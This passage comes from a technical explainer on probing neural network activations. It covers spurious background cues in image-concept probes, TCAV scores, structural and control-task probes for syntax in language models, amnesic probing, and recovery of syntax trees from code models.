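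| Segmentation, same weights at every position | 73% | 61% |

The standard probe's accuracy falls almost to chance. A segmentation probe also learns from the object's outline. Its score is the sum of contributions from the 49 grid positions, and training raises the contributions where the object is and lowers them elsewhere. Its accuracy drops only 4 points on new backgrounds, but it was much lower to begin with. Even the best probe in the table is right only 61% of the time when the background doesn't help.

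The study also measured how much of each probe's positive evidence came from inside the object's outline, which was 16% for the standard probe and 23% for the segmentation probe. The segmentation probe had an advantage on this measure because it was trained on such outlines. The percentages are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the objects cover. If an object fills a fifth of a photograph, evidence spread evenly over the photograph would put 20% inside the object.

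A horse pasted onto a random background is an unnatural image, and this alone could confuse a probe. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separates the effect of pasting from the effect of an unsuitable background. It tested a ResNet-50 on nine broad classes, such as "bird" and "vehicle". The network's accuracy was 96.2% on original photographs, 82.3% when the object was pasted onto a background from another image of the same class, and 76.3% when the background came from a random class. So the network lost about 14 of the 20 points even when the background suited the object. The split may be different for probes, since these results concern the network's own answers. Still, cutting and pasting probably explains part of the 28-point drop, and a test with backgrounds from the same category would show how much.

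Size may matter too. The study included objects that cover as little as 1% of the image, which is half the area of one grid position. People also rely on context to recognise something that small.

Pasting alone can't explain why models recognize objects less accurately in unrelated scenes, though. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on objects pasted into scenes that varied in how closely they related to the objects. Accuracy fell steadily as the scenes became less related, by about 9 to 19 points overall. All the images in this comparison were composites, and the decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and placement and, in a separate sample, for visible edges around it. When they removed the object, six representative models still identified its class from the background 13.3% of the time, with 1,000 classes to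 choose from.

Image classifiers themselves use the background as evidence. A "car" probe that responds to roads may have picked up a correlation that the network does not use, or it may be accurately detecting a mixture of car and road that the network uses. Researchers could distinguish these cases by testing the network and the probe on the same composite images of cars away from roads. If the network still classifies the object as a car but the probe does not detect it, the probe has failed to find information that is in the network.

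A network that gives the wrong answer may still contain information about the right one. Bersch and colleagues studied a Vision Transformer, which processes a photograph as a grid of patches. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the right class, and in 98.7% of those cases the right class was among the model's top five answers. They didn't test whether networks like ResNet50 fail in the same way.

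### Sky in the corners

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues divided a probe's score, w·h + b, among the 49 grid positions to see which parts of a photograph the probe responds to. Each position's value is the sum of its entries in h, each multiplied by its weight in w, plus 1/49 of the constant b. The 49 values add up to the probe's score and can be laid over the photograph as a map.

For "building", the maps often highlighted the upper corners. The researchers suspect the probe uses sky there as a sign that the picture was taken outdoors. They were surprised that the maps highlighted one spot instead of the whole sky, and suggest that the network encodes position, because it processes the edges of an image slightly differently from the middle.

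Most of the effect has a simpler explanation. A standard probe has separate weights for every position, and in a picture of a building, sky may be most reliably visible in the corners. The probe could learn to use the corners even if the network's features were the same everywhere. Probes with the same weights at every position can't do this, and they showed the corner pattern much less often. But the pattern didn't disappear completely, so the network may also encode some information about position.

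The vectors for other objects also seem to reflect whether a scene is indoors or outdoors. The cosine similarity is 0.54 between "countertop" and "toilet" but −0.37 between "sky" and "toilet". Toilets and sky rarely appear in the same photograph, although they are not opposites by definition. A useful test set for "building" would include close-ups of walls with no sky and pictures of open sea with a lot of sky.

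### Does moving towards "dog" favour dogs?

So far, the tests have examined what makes a probe's score rise. A TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") instead measures whether moving an activation along the vector raises the network's output for a class. For one image, the effect of a tiny step is

S = g·v

where v is the concept vector and g is the gradient, which lists how fast the output for the class changes with each entry of the activation. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S is positive. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0.3, −0.1), S is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, so the image counts. With g = (0.1, −0.2), S is −0.10, and it doesn't. A score of 0.7 means that 70% of the images count, however small the effects are.

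The original method, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Explaining Explainability*, uses only images of the class being tested. For example, one might use pictures of zebras to measure how often a step towards "striped" raises the output for "zebra". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used images of the concept instead. Using pictures of dogs, they calculated a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 117 of which are dog breeds. A step towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time. For most other classes, the figure was close to 50%, the value they expected for an irrelevant concept.

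This is good evidence that the "dog" probes detect something about dogs. A vector that pointed only towards grass or sofas should also have given higher scores to other things that people photograph on grass or sofas. But some primates had higher scores too, and at several late layers the dog breeds didn't stand out. "Dog" is also a convenient choice, because few of the other 147 categories have so many matching classes in ImageNet.

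A TCAV score can't separate concepts that share a vector. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled. If a vector for "striped" also points towards "red", the score for "striped" combines the network's sensitivity to both. They recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any scores. They also recommend training vectors at several layers, since a concept's vectors at different layers can affect the output differently.

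### Why a probe uses the grass

A probe may use grass even if the activation measures horses perfectly, just as the probe in the four-file example also used prose. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens as long as grass correlates with the right label in the images closest to the boundary. Their proof starts with a clean probe and tilts it slightly.

In a two-feature example, the first entry of the activation measures horses and the second measures grass. The photographs nearest the boundary are a horse on grass at (1, 0.5) and an indoor scene without a horse at (−1, −0.5). A clean probe uses only the first entry and has a margin of 1. If its direction tilts by 10 degrees towards grass, the margin becomes

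1 × cos 10° + 0.5 × sin 10° = 0.985 + 0.087 = 1.07

The tilt reduces the horse entry's contribution by 0.015 and increases the grass entry's by 0.087. For small angles, the loss grows with the square of the angle, while the gain grows in proportion to the angle. So some tilt always produces a net gain, however weak the grass entry is.

The best tilt in this example is about 27 degrees, which gives grass half as much weight as horses. If the training set included a horse on a beach at (1, −0.5), the clean probe would be best, because any tilt towards grass would bring that photograph closer to the boundary. A few atypical examples that are hard to classify may therefore help more than many typical ones.

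A model can rely on a correlated feature even when another feature predicts the label perfectly, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their artificial data, one entry always gave the correct label, as 1 or −1. Another entry agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 more contained noise. A logistic regression classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. But on new data where the large entry agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even though the first entry still gave the correct label. The model had relied on the large entry, which needed only a small weight to have a big effect, and had used the noise to memorise the training examples where that entry was wrong.

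Puli and colleagues propose training methods that push all examples towards the same distance from the boundary, instead of making the smallest distance as large as possible. For their artificial data, they prove that a probe uses only the perfect entry if all examples are exactly the same distance from its boundary. The proof requires more examples than entries, so it does not cover the object probes, which had 100 examples and about 100,000 entries.

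A network can also favour a correlated feature during its own training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network that has to learn whether exactly one of two inputs is on, while a simpler feature also predicts the label in the training data. The simpler feature competes with the real one and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when the correlation is at its maximum. Even an ideal probe might then find little of the real concept in the network.

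### A different set of photographs

A probe also depends on the collection its examples come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues analysed a single scene classifier using ADE20k and Pascal, two of the collections in Broden. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one vector on each collection. The probes worked well on both. On average, a photograph with the concept scored higher than one without it in 92% of random pairs from ADE20k and 88% from Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of less than 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

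The choice of collection also changed the explanations. A simpler method lists the objects most closely associated with a predicted scene. For "hockey arena", it listed grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, but plaything and road when it used Pascal.

Two probes with nearly perpendicular vectors may still detect the same concept, because a network may encode it in several entries and each probe may rely on different ones. Random differences between samples also lower the similarity, so the figure needs a baseline from probes trained on two halves of the same collection. Testing the ADE20k probe on Pascal photographs and the Pascal probe on ADE20k photographs would be even more informative. If both did well, the difference between their vectors would matter less for detection, although the vectors could still have different effects in steering.

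Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's 10,103 images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's 19,733. If researchers pool the two collections, about 92% of the photographs with dogs come from Pascal, compared with about 31% of those without. A probe that detected only the style of Pascal's photographs would then score about 81% on a balanced test for dogs. Nobody has shown that the Broden probes do this. To rule it out, researchers could use equal numbers of photographs with and without dogs from each collection.

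The choice of negative examples matters for the same reason. A vector marks the difference between two sets of images, but the concept's name describes only the positive set. Nicolson and colleagues found that using different negatives could substantially change what a vector meant in a network that classifies skin lesions.

### The same checks on text and code

The false-positive method needs only labels and many negative examples, so it also works for text and code. Reading the false positives may be more useful than training on them. If a probe for Java comments flags files that have none, a researcher can check whether those files contain long error messages. Missing labels are less of a problem in code, because a program can find every comment.

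Replacing the background works better in code than in photographs, where pasting in an object can leave visible edges. A researcher can insert the same comment into hundreds of unrelated Java files, and each file will still be valid. The Java comment study instead removed the comments and kept the code the same. In ordinary text, moving a sentence into a new paragraph can make the passage incoherent, so the test needs a control like the same-class backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues.

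Maps of a probe's score are harder to interpret. Software can mark exactly which tokens belong to a comment, but a language model's activation at a later token also contains information about earlier ones. A "comment" probe that responds just after a comment may therefore still be detecting the comment. But a strong response at the top of every file would suggest that the probe is detecting licence headers, much as the corners suggested sky.

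Calculating a TCAV score requires an output that should respond to the concept. For code comments, this could be the probability that the next token is `//`. A probe that detects comments might still get a low score, because reading one comment need not make the model more likely to start another.

Kumar and colleagues propose a measure that suits text, the spuriousness score:

|1 − A/A\*|

A is the probe's accuracy on examples where the usual correlation fails, and A\* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples. If the clean probe gets 90% right and the tested probe gets 60%, the score is 0.33. The invented prose detector was wrong about all 20 files that contained comments or prose but not both, so its score would be 1. To get a clean probe, a researcher could train one only on files that contain prose, half of them with comments and half without, so that prose no longer predicts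 the label. On artificial sentences, Kumar and colleagues also measured a classifier's reliance on the correlated property directly, by changing that property and seeing how much the classifier's output changed. The two measures agreed well, with a correlation of 0.83.

The score covers only correlations that someone has thought of and labelled. Training probes on different collections can reveal others. Suppose a comment probe trained on Apache projects fails on students' homework, while one trained on homework does well there. The Apache probe has then probably learned something specific to Apache files, even if nobody knows what it is.

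## Grammatical structure in sentences

A probe for comments or horses gives a yes-or-no result for one input. Grammar is harder to test this way because it consists of links between words. In the linguist Noam Chomsky's grammatical but nonsensical sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", "green" describes "ideas", and "ideas" is the subject of "sleep". A dependency tree is a diagram of such links. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole trees in the activations of language models trained only on plain text.

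A simple probe could rebuild most of a sentence's grammatical tree from a network's representations. Later control experiments ruled out some obvious explanations for this result. But the probes also rely heavily on how close together words are, and there is only limited evidence that networks use the trees.

### A tree as a set of distances

Chomsky's sentence has four links: Colourless–ideas, green–ideas, ideas–sleep and sleep–furiously. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. The distance from "Colourless" to "furiously" is 3, by way of "ideas" and "sleep". "Colourless" and "green" are neighbours in the sentence, but their distance in the tree is 2. Anyone who knows all the distances can redraw the tree by linking each pair of words at distance 1.

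The structural probe multiplies the activations by a matrix B and measures squared distances between the results:

d²(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two words, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of x. Training adjusts B to make d² as close as possible to the distance in the tree, over all pairs of words in thousands of sentences. The same B is used for every sentence.

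Here is an invented result that fits the example perfectly:

| Word | Position after multiplying by B | Links from "sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| sleep | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| ideas | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Colourless | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| green | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| furiously | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Subtracting "furiously" from "Colourless" gives (1, 1, 0, −1), and the squares add up to 3, the number of links between the two words. This method works for any tree because each link has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Ordinary distances wouldn't work for this tree. "Colourless", "green" and "sleep" are each 1 away from "ideas" and 2 away from each other, so "ideas" would have to lie halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three different points. Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they worked better in practice.

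In the table, the squared length of each position also equals the word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the main verb. Depth shows which word in a link depends on the other, and Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for it. On the best layer of BERT-large, this probe found the top word of the tree in 90.1% of sentences.

To score the distance probe, they joined up all the words of a sentence using the links with the smallest total distance, and counted how many of those links were in the tree that linguists had drawn. Five words can form 125 different trees, and each possible link occurs in 40% of them, so random guessing would get 40% of the links right. In a 25-word sentence it would get only 8%. The results on newspaper sentences were:

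| What the distances come from | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8% |
| An untrained layer on top of those vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The low score for the word vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model, shows that the probe can't learn to parse from just any informative input. The untrained layer is a harder comparison because it mixes information from the surrounding words, using random weights. It has learned nothing about English, yet it beats the word chain by 11 points. Training accounts for the remaining 23 points between the untrained layer and BERT.

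BERT-large's activations have 1,024 entries, but giving Bh more than 64 or 128 entries did not improve the trees. This is good evidence that the tree information can be decoded in a compact, linear form. The decoded trees still contain errors. With 82.5% of links correct, a 25-word sentence has about four wrong links out of 24.

### Random labels for words

A probe may learn a task from its labelled examples and need the activations only to recognise words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels. If "sleep" was assigned "adjective", it counted as an adjective in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label from training.

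Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For ELMo's first layer, the results were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe is itself a small neural network, and it learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo encodes parts of speech. Shrinking the probe removes much of its ability to learn arbitrary labels, with almost no loss of accuracy on real ones.

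Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on its first and barely more than the 96.3% it reached on an untrained layer. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained layer succeed by recognising words, while those on the second layer have to rely on something the network has learned.

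The 71.2% shows how much the linear probe could memorise. It doesn't show how much the probe memorised when it had real labels to learn, so selectivity isn't the share of accuracy that comes from grammar. Selectivity scores also aren't comparable across tasks. In the control for grammatical links, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. This gives three options, compared with 45 in the part-of-speech control, and even the simplest link probe had a selectivity of only 6.6.

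Two later papers dispute the control. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that it removes ambiguity. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same label. They also question why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning a language involves so much of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. That doubt is reasonable, because the activations supply the word's identity, and some make it easier to read than others.

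Random labels for words wouldn't expose other shortcuts, as the invented prose detector showed, but researchers can design similar controls for them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control gives each position its own random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, so they detect more than position.

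### Sentences of invented words

A grammar probe could use the meanings of words, rather than grammar, to guess how they are linked. Given "chef", "cooked" and "soup", for example, it could rely on what chefs usually do. To remove this clue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had suitable endings, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", and kept the syntax trees the same. They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on the altered ones.

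Every probe performed worse. One type is trained to predict the whole tree rather than each distance. The share of links it placed correctly fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though with BERT it was still 20.4 points higher than with the best baseline that ignores context. Hewitt and Manning's probe was scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell slightly below a baseline that links each word to the next.

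Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they do not conclude that the models lack grammar, since the probes may be at fault. The drop may also occur because invented words are unfamiliar to the network as well as meaningless, which could make the activations unusual, like those for a pasted horse. Researchers could test this by replacing the words with randomly chosen real ones of the same type, which would give nonsense like Chomsky's in familiar vocabulary. If the probes performed well on those sentences, unfamiliar words would explain much of the drop. BERT's remaining lead shows that its probe does not work by meaning alone.

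### The sentence already contains the grammar

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. A network computes its activations from the sentence, and processing can lose information but never add any. If T is a grammatical label, S the sentence and R its activations, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I(T; R) is the uncertainty about T that R removes. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is very likely, someone could in principle work backwards from R to S. The activations then contain everything the sentence does, and the two sides are equal. So a perfect probe would find the same amount of grammar in any such network, trained or not. It would measure a fact about English.

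The usual reply is that information has to be in a usable form. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore measures how much information a chosen family of probes can extract from a network's activations, beyond what the same family can extract from a baseline such as the word alone. Unlike the total information, this amount can grow as the network processes a sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations. Labels that are harder to extract take more bits.

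Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may be what researchers want to measure, and their experiment shows why it matters. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, but the probes had limited data to learn from and extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages.

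For grammatical relations, BERT gave at most 12% more information than fastText, as a share of the total uncertainty about the relation. Knowing the word alone removes most of that uncertainty, which limits how much BERT can add. In English, the uncertainty starts at 4.48 bits. FastText reduces it to 1.00 bit and BERT to 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains after fastText.

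The objection rules out interpreting a successful probe as evidence that the network created grammatical information. It does not affect the structural probe's main claim, which is that the network represents this information in a simple format. Both the claim and the objection leave open whether the network uses the information.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether it still predicted words correctly. The method has four steps:

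1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

Removing anything might do damage, so a control removes the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal, and its final activations had 768 dimensions:

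| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
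| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that probes can detect but the network doesn't seem to need at this point in the network. Probes detect them far better than chance, yet removing information about them does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers.

Parts of speech are the clearest case of a concept that the model uses. Removing detailed part-of-speech information lowers performance by 44 points more than removing random directions does. Performance drops even further when grammatical relations are removed, but this is much weaker evidence of use, because the method removed nearly all of the activation and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

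The paper is best known for finding that probe accuracy doesn't track how much the model uses a property. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between accuracy and damage is close to zero (about −0.09 when calculated from the table). But this result depends on how one measures accuracy. A probe for names gets 93.5%, while always answering "not a name" gets 86.1%. If one ranks the properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the correlation with damage rises to 0.77. Six properties are too few to settle whether accuracy tracks use. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation, because a single clear exception is enough to show that a model need not use information that a probe can decode.

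In this experiment, however, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to copy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing the starts of phrases lowered it to 56.9%, slightly below the random control's 57.5%, and removing the ends lowered it to 56.2%, against 57.3% for the control. BERT may therefore make some small use of phrase boundaries when it has to work out a missing word.

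Kumar and colleagues proved that probes pick up correlated features, so removal can also take out more than the named property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its final step. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy rose from 12.3% to 92.7%, so the labels are enough to repair the damage, though removal may still have taken out other information. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that removal did take out other information.

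Both Elazar and colleagues and *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) require a successful probe before testing whether a network uses the information. This requirement saves effort, but it could have ruled out testing the middle layers of the network that counted objects.

### Nearby words and distant ones

A probe's average score on ordinary text can hide which sentences it gets wrong. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested probes on both ordinary sentences and 80,000 specially built ones. It compared structural probes with a newer "polar" probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link between words, using Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large.

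The probes tend to link words that are close together. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The probes were also less accurate on links deep in the tree, and at a depth of 10 in ordinary text they did no better than distances between the raw activations.

Center-embedded sentences help separate the effect of depth from the effect of distance between words. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are the most deeply embedded pair but also the closest together. The probes did better on such inner pairs than on the outer ones, so closeness mattered more than depth.

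A single extra phrase can cause a probe to get a sentence's structure wrong. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". A sentence's tree has a fixed number of links, so the wrong link replaces a correct one, often the one between the preposition and its noun. Errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. People make similar mistakes, but rarely in sentences this simple. The problem was milder in BERT, which can use the context on both sides of a word.

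These results qualify an early example in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about Hewitt and Manning's work. In four sentences, a probe on BERT placed the subject and verb close together despite the nouns between them. Four sentences and one model weren't enough to show how often probes fail to do this.

A word's predictability had little effect on the probes' performance. This fits the suspicion that unfamiliar vocabulary, and not only missing meaning, lowered their performance in the invented-word test, because surprising words, unlike invented ones, are words the network encountered in training.

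Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for the failures. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour such links. The network may encode trees in a way that no linear probe can read accurately, or it may get the grammar wrong itself. The network's choice of verb could help to distinguish these explanations. If it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", it has kept track of the subject, and the fault probably lies with the probe. Overall, the probes still beat both the raw activations and a word-distance baseline by a wide margin.

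*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the probes' scores by type of link in five models. The probes did best on fixed expressions such as "as well as" and worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Distance explains more of this difference than rarity does. Nine in ten links in fixed expressions join adjacent words, while the range covering nine in ten of the clause links extends to 17 words. The training data contained 6,210 links of the "burned–forgot" type and only 1,393 in fixed expressions, so the probes did worse on the more common type.

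Three factors accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between types of link in BERT-base. Doubling the typical distance lowered the predicted accuracy by about 17 points. Accuracy was also lower when the words at the upper end of a link were more varied in meaning, and higher when the distances were more spread out. Vigneaux and colleagues think the effect of varied words shows that the models' grammar is not fully abstract. It could equally be a limit of the probe, which has to fit all those words with one matrix.

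They also probed a model trained on sentences with shuffled words. The probe recovered 9.3% of the links from this model, compared with 81.5% from BERT-base, so neither the probe nor the test sentences can produce the trees by themselves. But the result doesn't show whether the probe detects grammar or just how close words are to each other, because shuffling destroys both. The shuffled model also did far worse than simply linking each word to the next would, so Hewitt and Manning's untrained layer, which preserves word order, remains the more demanding comparison.

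Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that the models use the structure their probes detect. One could test this by hiding the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are big" and shifting the activation at its position so that the probe places it nearer to "cabinet" than to "keys". If the model then gave "is" a higher probability than "are", and random shifts of the same length didn't have this effect, that would be evidence that the model uses these distances to choose the verb.

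## Syntax trees in code models

The grammar of a programming language assigns a tree to every valid program. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt to recover these trees whole from language models' activations. With the best code models, the probe gets about three quarters of the tree right. But a model trained on English text instead of code came close, so the result is much better evidence that the trees can be decoded than that code models have learned the grammar.

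### From a tree to three lists and back

English dependency trees link words to other words. Syntax trees for code also have nodes that don't appear in the text, such as "block" or "assignment", so the probe has to supply labels as well as links. One of the paper's examples is a two-line piece of Python:

`selected = element`

`break`

Its tree looks like this:

- block
  - expression_statement
    - assignment: `selected`, `=`, `element`
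  - break_statement: `break`

A probe outputs numbers, so the method first turns the tree into lists:

1. Give every node exactly two branches. "Assignment" has three, so a blank node is added to join `=` and `element`. "Expression_statement" has only one branch, so it merges with "assignment". "Break_statement" has a single token under it, so it becomes a label on that token.
2. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, find the lowest node above both, and write down its height and its label.
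3. Write down the labels that belong to single tokens. Here only `break` has one.

| Neighbouring tokens | Lowest shared node | Height |
|---|---|---|
| `selected` and `=` | expression_statement + assignment | 2 |
| `=` and `element` | blank | 1 |
| `element` and `break` | block | 3 |

Rebuilding the tree starts with a split at the greatest height, 3, which is labeled "block" and separates `break` from the rest of the code. The next greatest height, 2, separates `selected` from `= element`. Removing the blank node and restoring the merged labels gives back the original tree. Only the order of the heights matters, so (20, 5, 31) would work as well as (2, 1, 3).

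The probe predicts all three lists from the activations. It multiplies each token's activation h, which has 768 entries, by a matrix B that reduces it to a shorter list (128 entries in the main experiments). The predicted height for tokens i − 1 and i is

‖B(hᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ)‖²

This is the squared distance from Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, but it applies only to neighbouring tokens and only has to put the heights in the right order. To predict the label of a shared node, the probe compares the difference between the two tokens' reduced activations with a learned vector for each label and picks the best match. It predicts a single-token label the same way, using that token's reduced activation instead of the difference.

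A predicted node counts as correct if it has the right label and covers the right stretch of code. Suppose the probe correctly predicts "block" and "expression_statement", labels the assignment "augmented_assignment" (the construct for `+=`), and misses "break_statement". Two of the three predicted nodes are correct, so precision is 2/3. Two of the four real nodes were found, so recall is 2/4. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.57 here.

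### Seven networks, three languages

For each language, Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 code samples and tested it on 4,000. These are the F1 scores at each network's best layer:

| Network | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's word vectors alone | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same vectors with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa (English text) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
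| CodeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The middle layers did best. For Python, the peak was at layer 4 of 12 in GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 in CodeBERT and RoBERTa, and layer 7 in CodeT5.

Reducing the activations to between 64 and 128 entries gave the best trees, and keeping more made them worse. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that the models use only a small part of their activations for syntax. The experiment shows that a small part is enough for the probe, but syntax may also be present elsewhere, as parts of speech were in Elazar and colleagues' experiment on English. The drop at larger sizes is partly due to the probe's design. The rows of B must be perpendicular and of length one, so every direction the probe keeps counts fully towards the distance, even if it has little to do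 with syntax.

### What the random layers rule out

The random network keeps CodeBERT's trained word vectors but has random weights in its layers. Its score of 0.37 shows that 20,000 labelled samples are not enough for this probe to learn parsing from word vectors, either alone or mixed by random layers. The trained network scores 38 points higher, and that difference depends on something its layers acquired in training. Tests with random labels instead measure how much a probe can memorise.

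The trained layers may only have learned to make information about nearby tokens easy to read, though, rather than to represent a tree. The random layers hardly did even that, since they raised the Python score by only one point and slightly lowered the JavaScript score. In Hewitt and Manning's experiment on English, the untrained layer helped far more, so it was a much harder baseline to beat. A comparable control for code would give the probe the word vectors of each token and of, say, three tokens on either side. If the probe then scored 0.60, most of the 38 points would come from access to nearby tokens.

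### A model that learned from English

*AST-Probe* lists RoBERTa's training data as books and English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's programming articles contain some code, but hardly enough to teach the grammar of Go. Even so, in all three languages RoBERTa scores 82% to 84% of the way from the random network to the best code model. For Python, it slightly outperforms CodeBERTa, which was trained on code but has only half as many layers.

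Hernández López and colleagues take this to mean that RoBERTa can "understand syntactic information of code". Another reading is that the probe supplies the grammar. RoBERTa's activations carry information about which tokens are nearby and in what order, and the probe learns from 20,000 labelled trees what those arrangements mean in Python. Nothing in RoBERTa's training would have given it the category "augmented_assignment", but the probe has a vector for it. Training on English may also lead a network to track things that are useful in code, such as brackets, lists, and clauses inside clauses.

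Both explanations apply equally to the code models, so a score of 0.75 can't by itself show that CodeBERT learned Python's grammar from code. The evidence for that is CodeBERT's 7-point lead over RoBERTa, which needs its own control because the random network used only CodeBERT's word vectors.

### How far simple rules can go

A sceptic could object that code is regular enough for a probe to score highly without detecting any abstract structure. *Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (2025) summarises earlier research that found code to be as predictable as English, or more predictable on one measure. Designers also make programming languages unambiguous, so a parser can compute the tree with certainty. Pimentel and colleagues' point about English therefore applies even more strongly to code, because activations that preserve the code contain the whole tree, whatever the network has learned.

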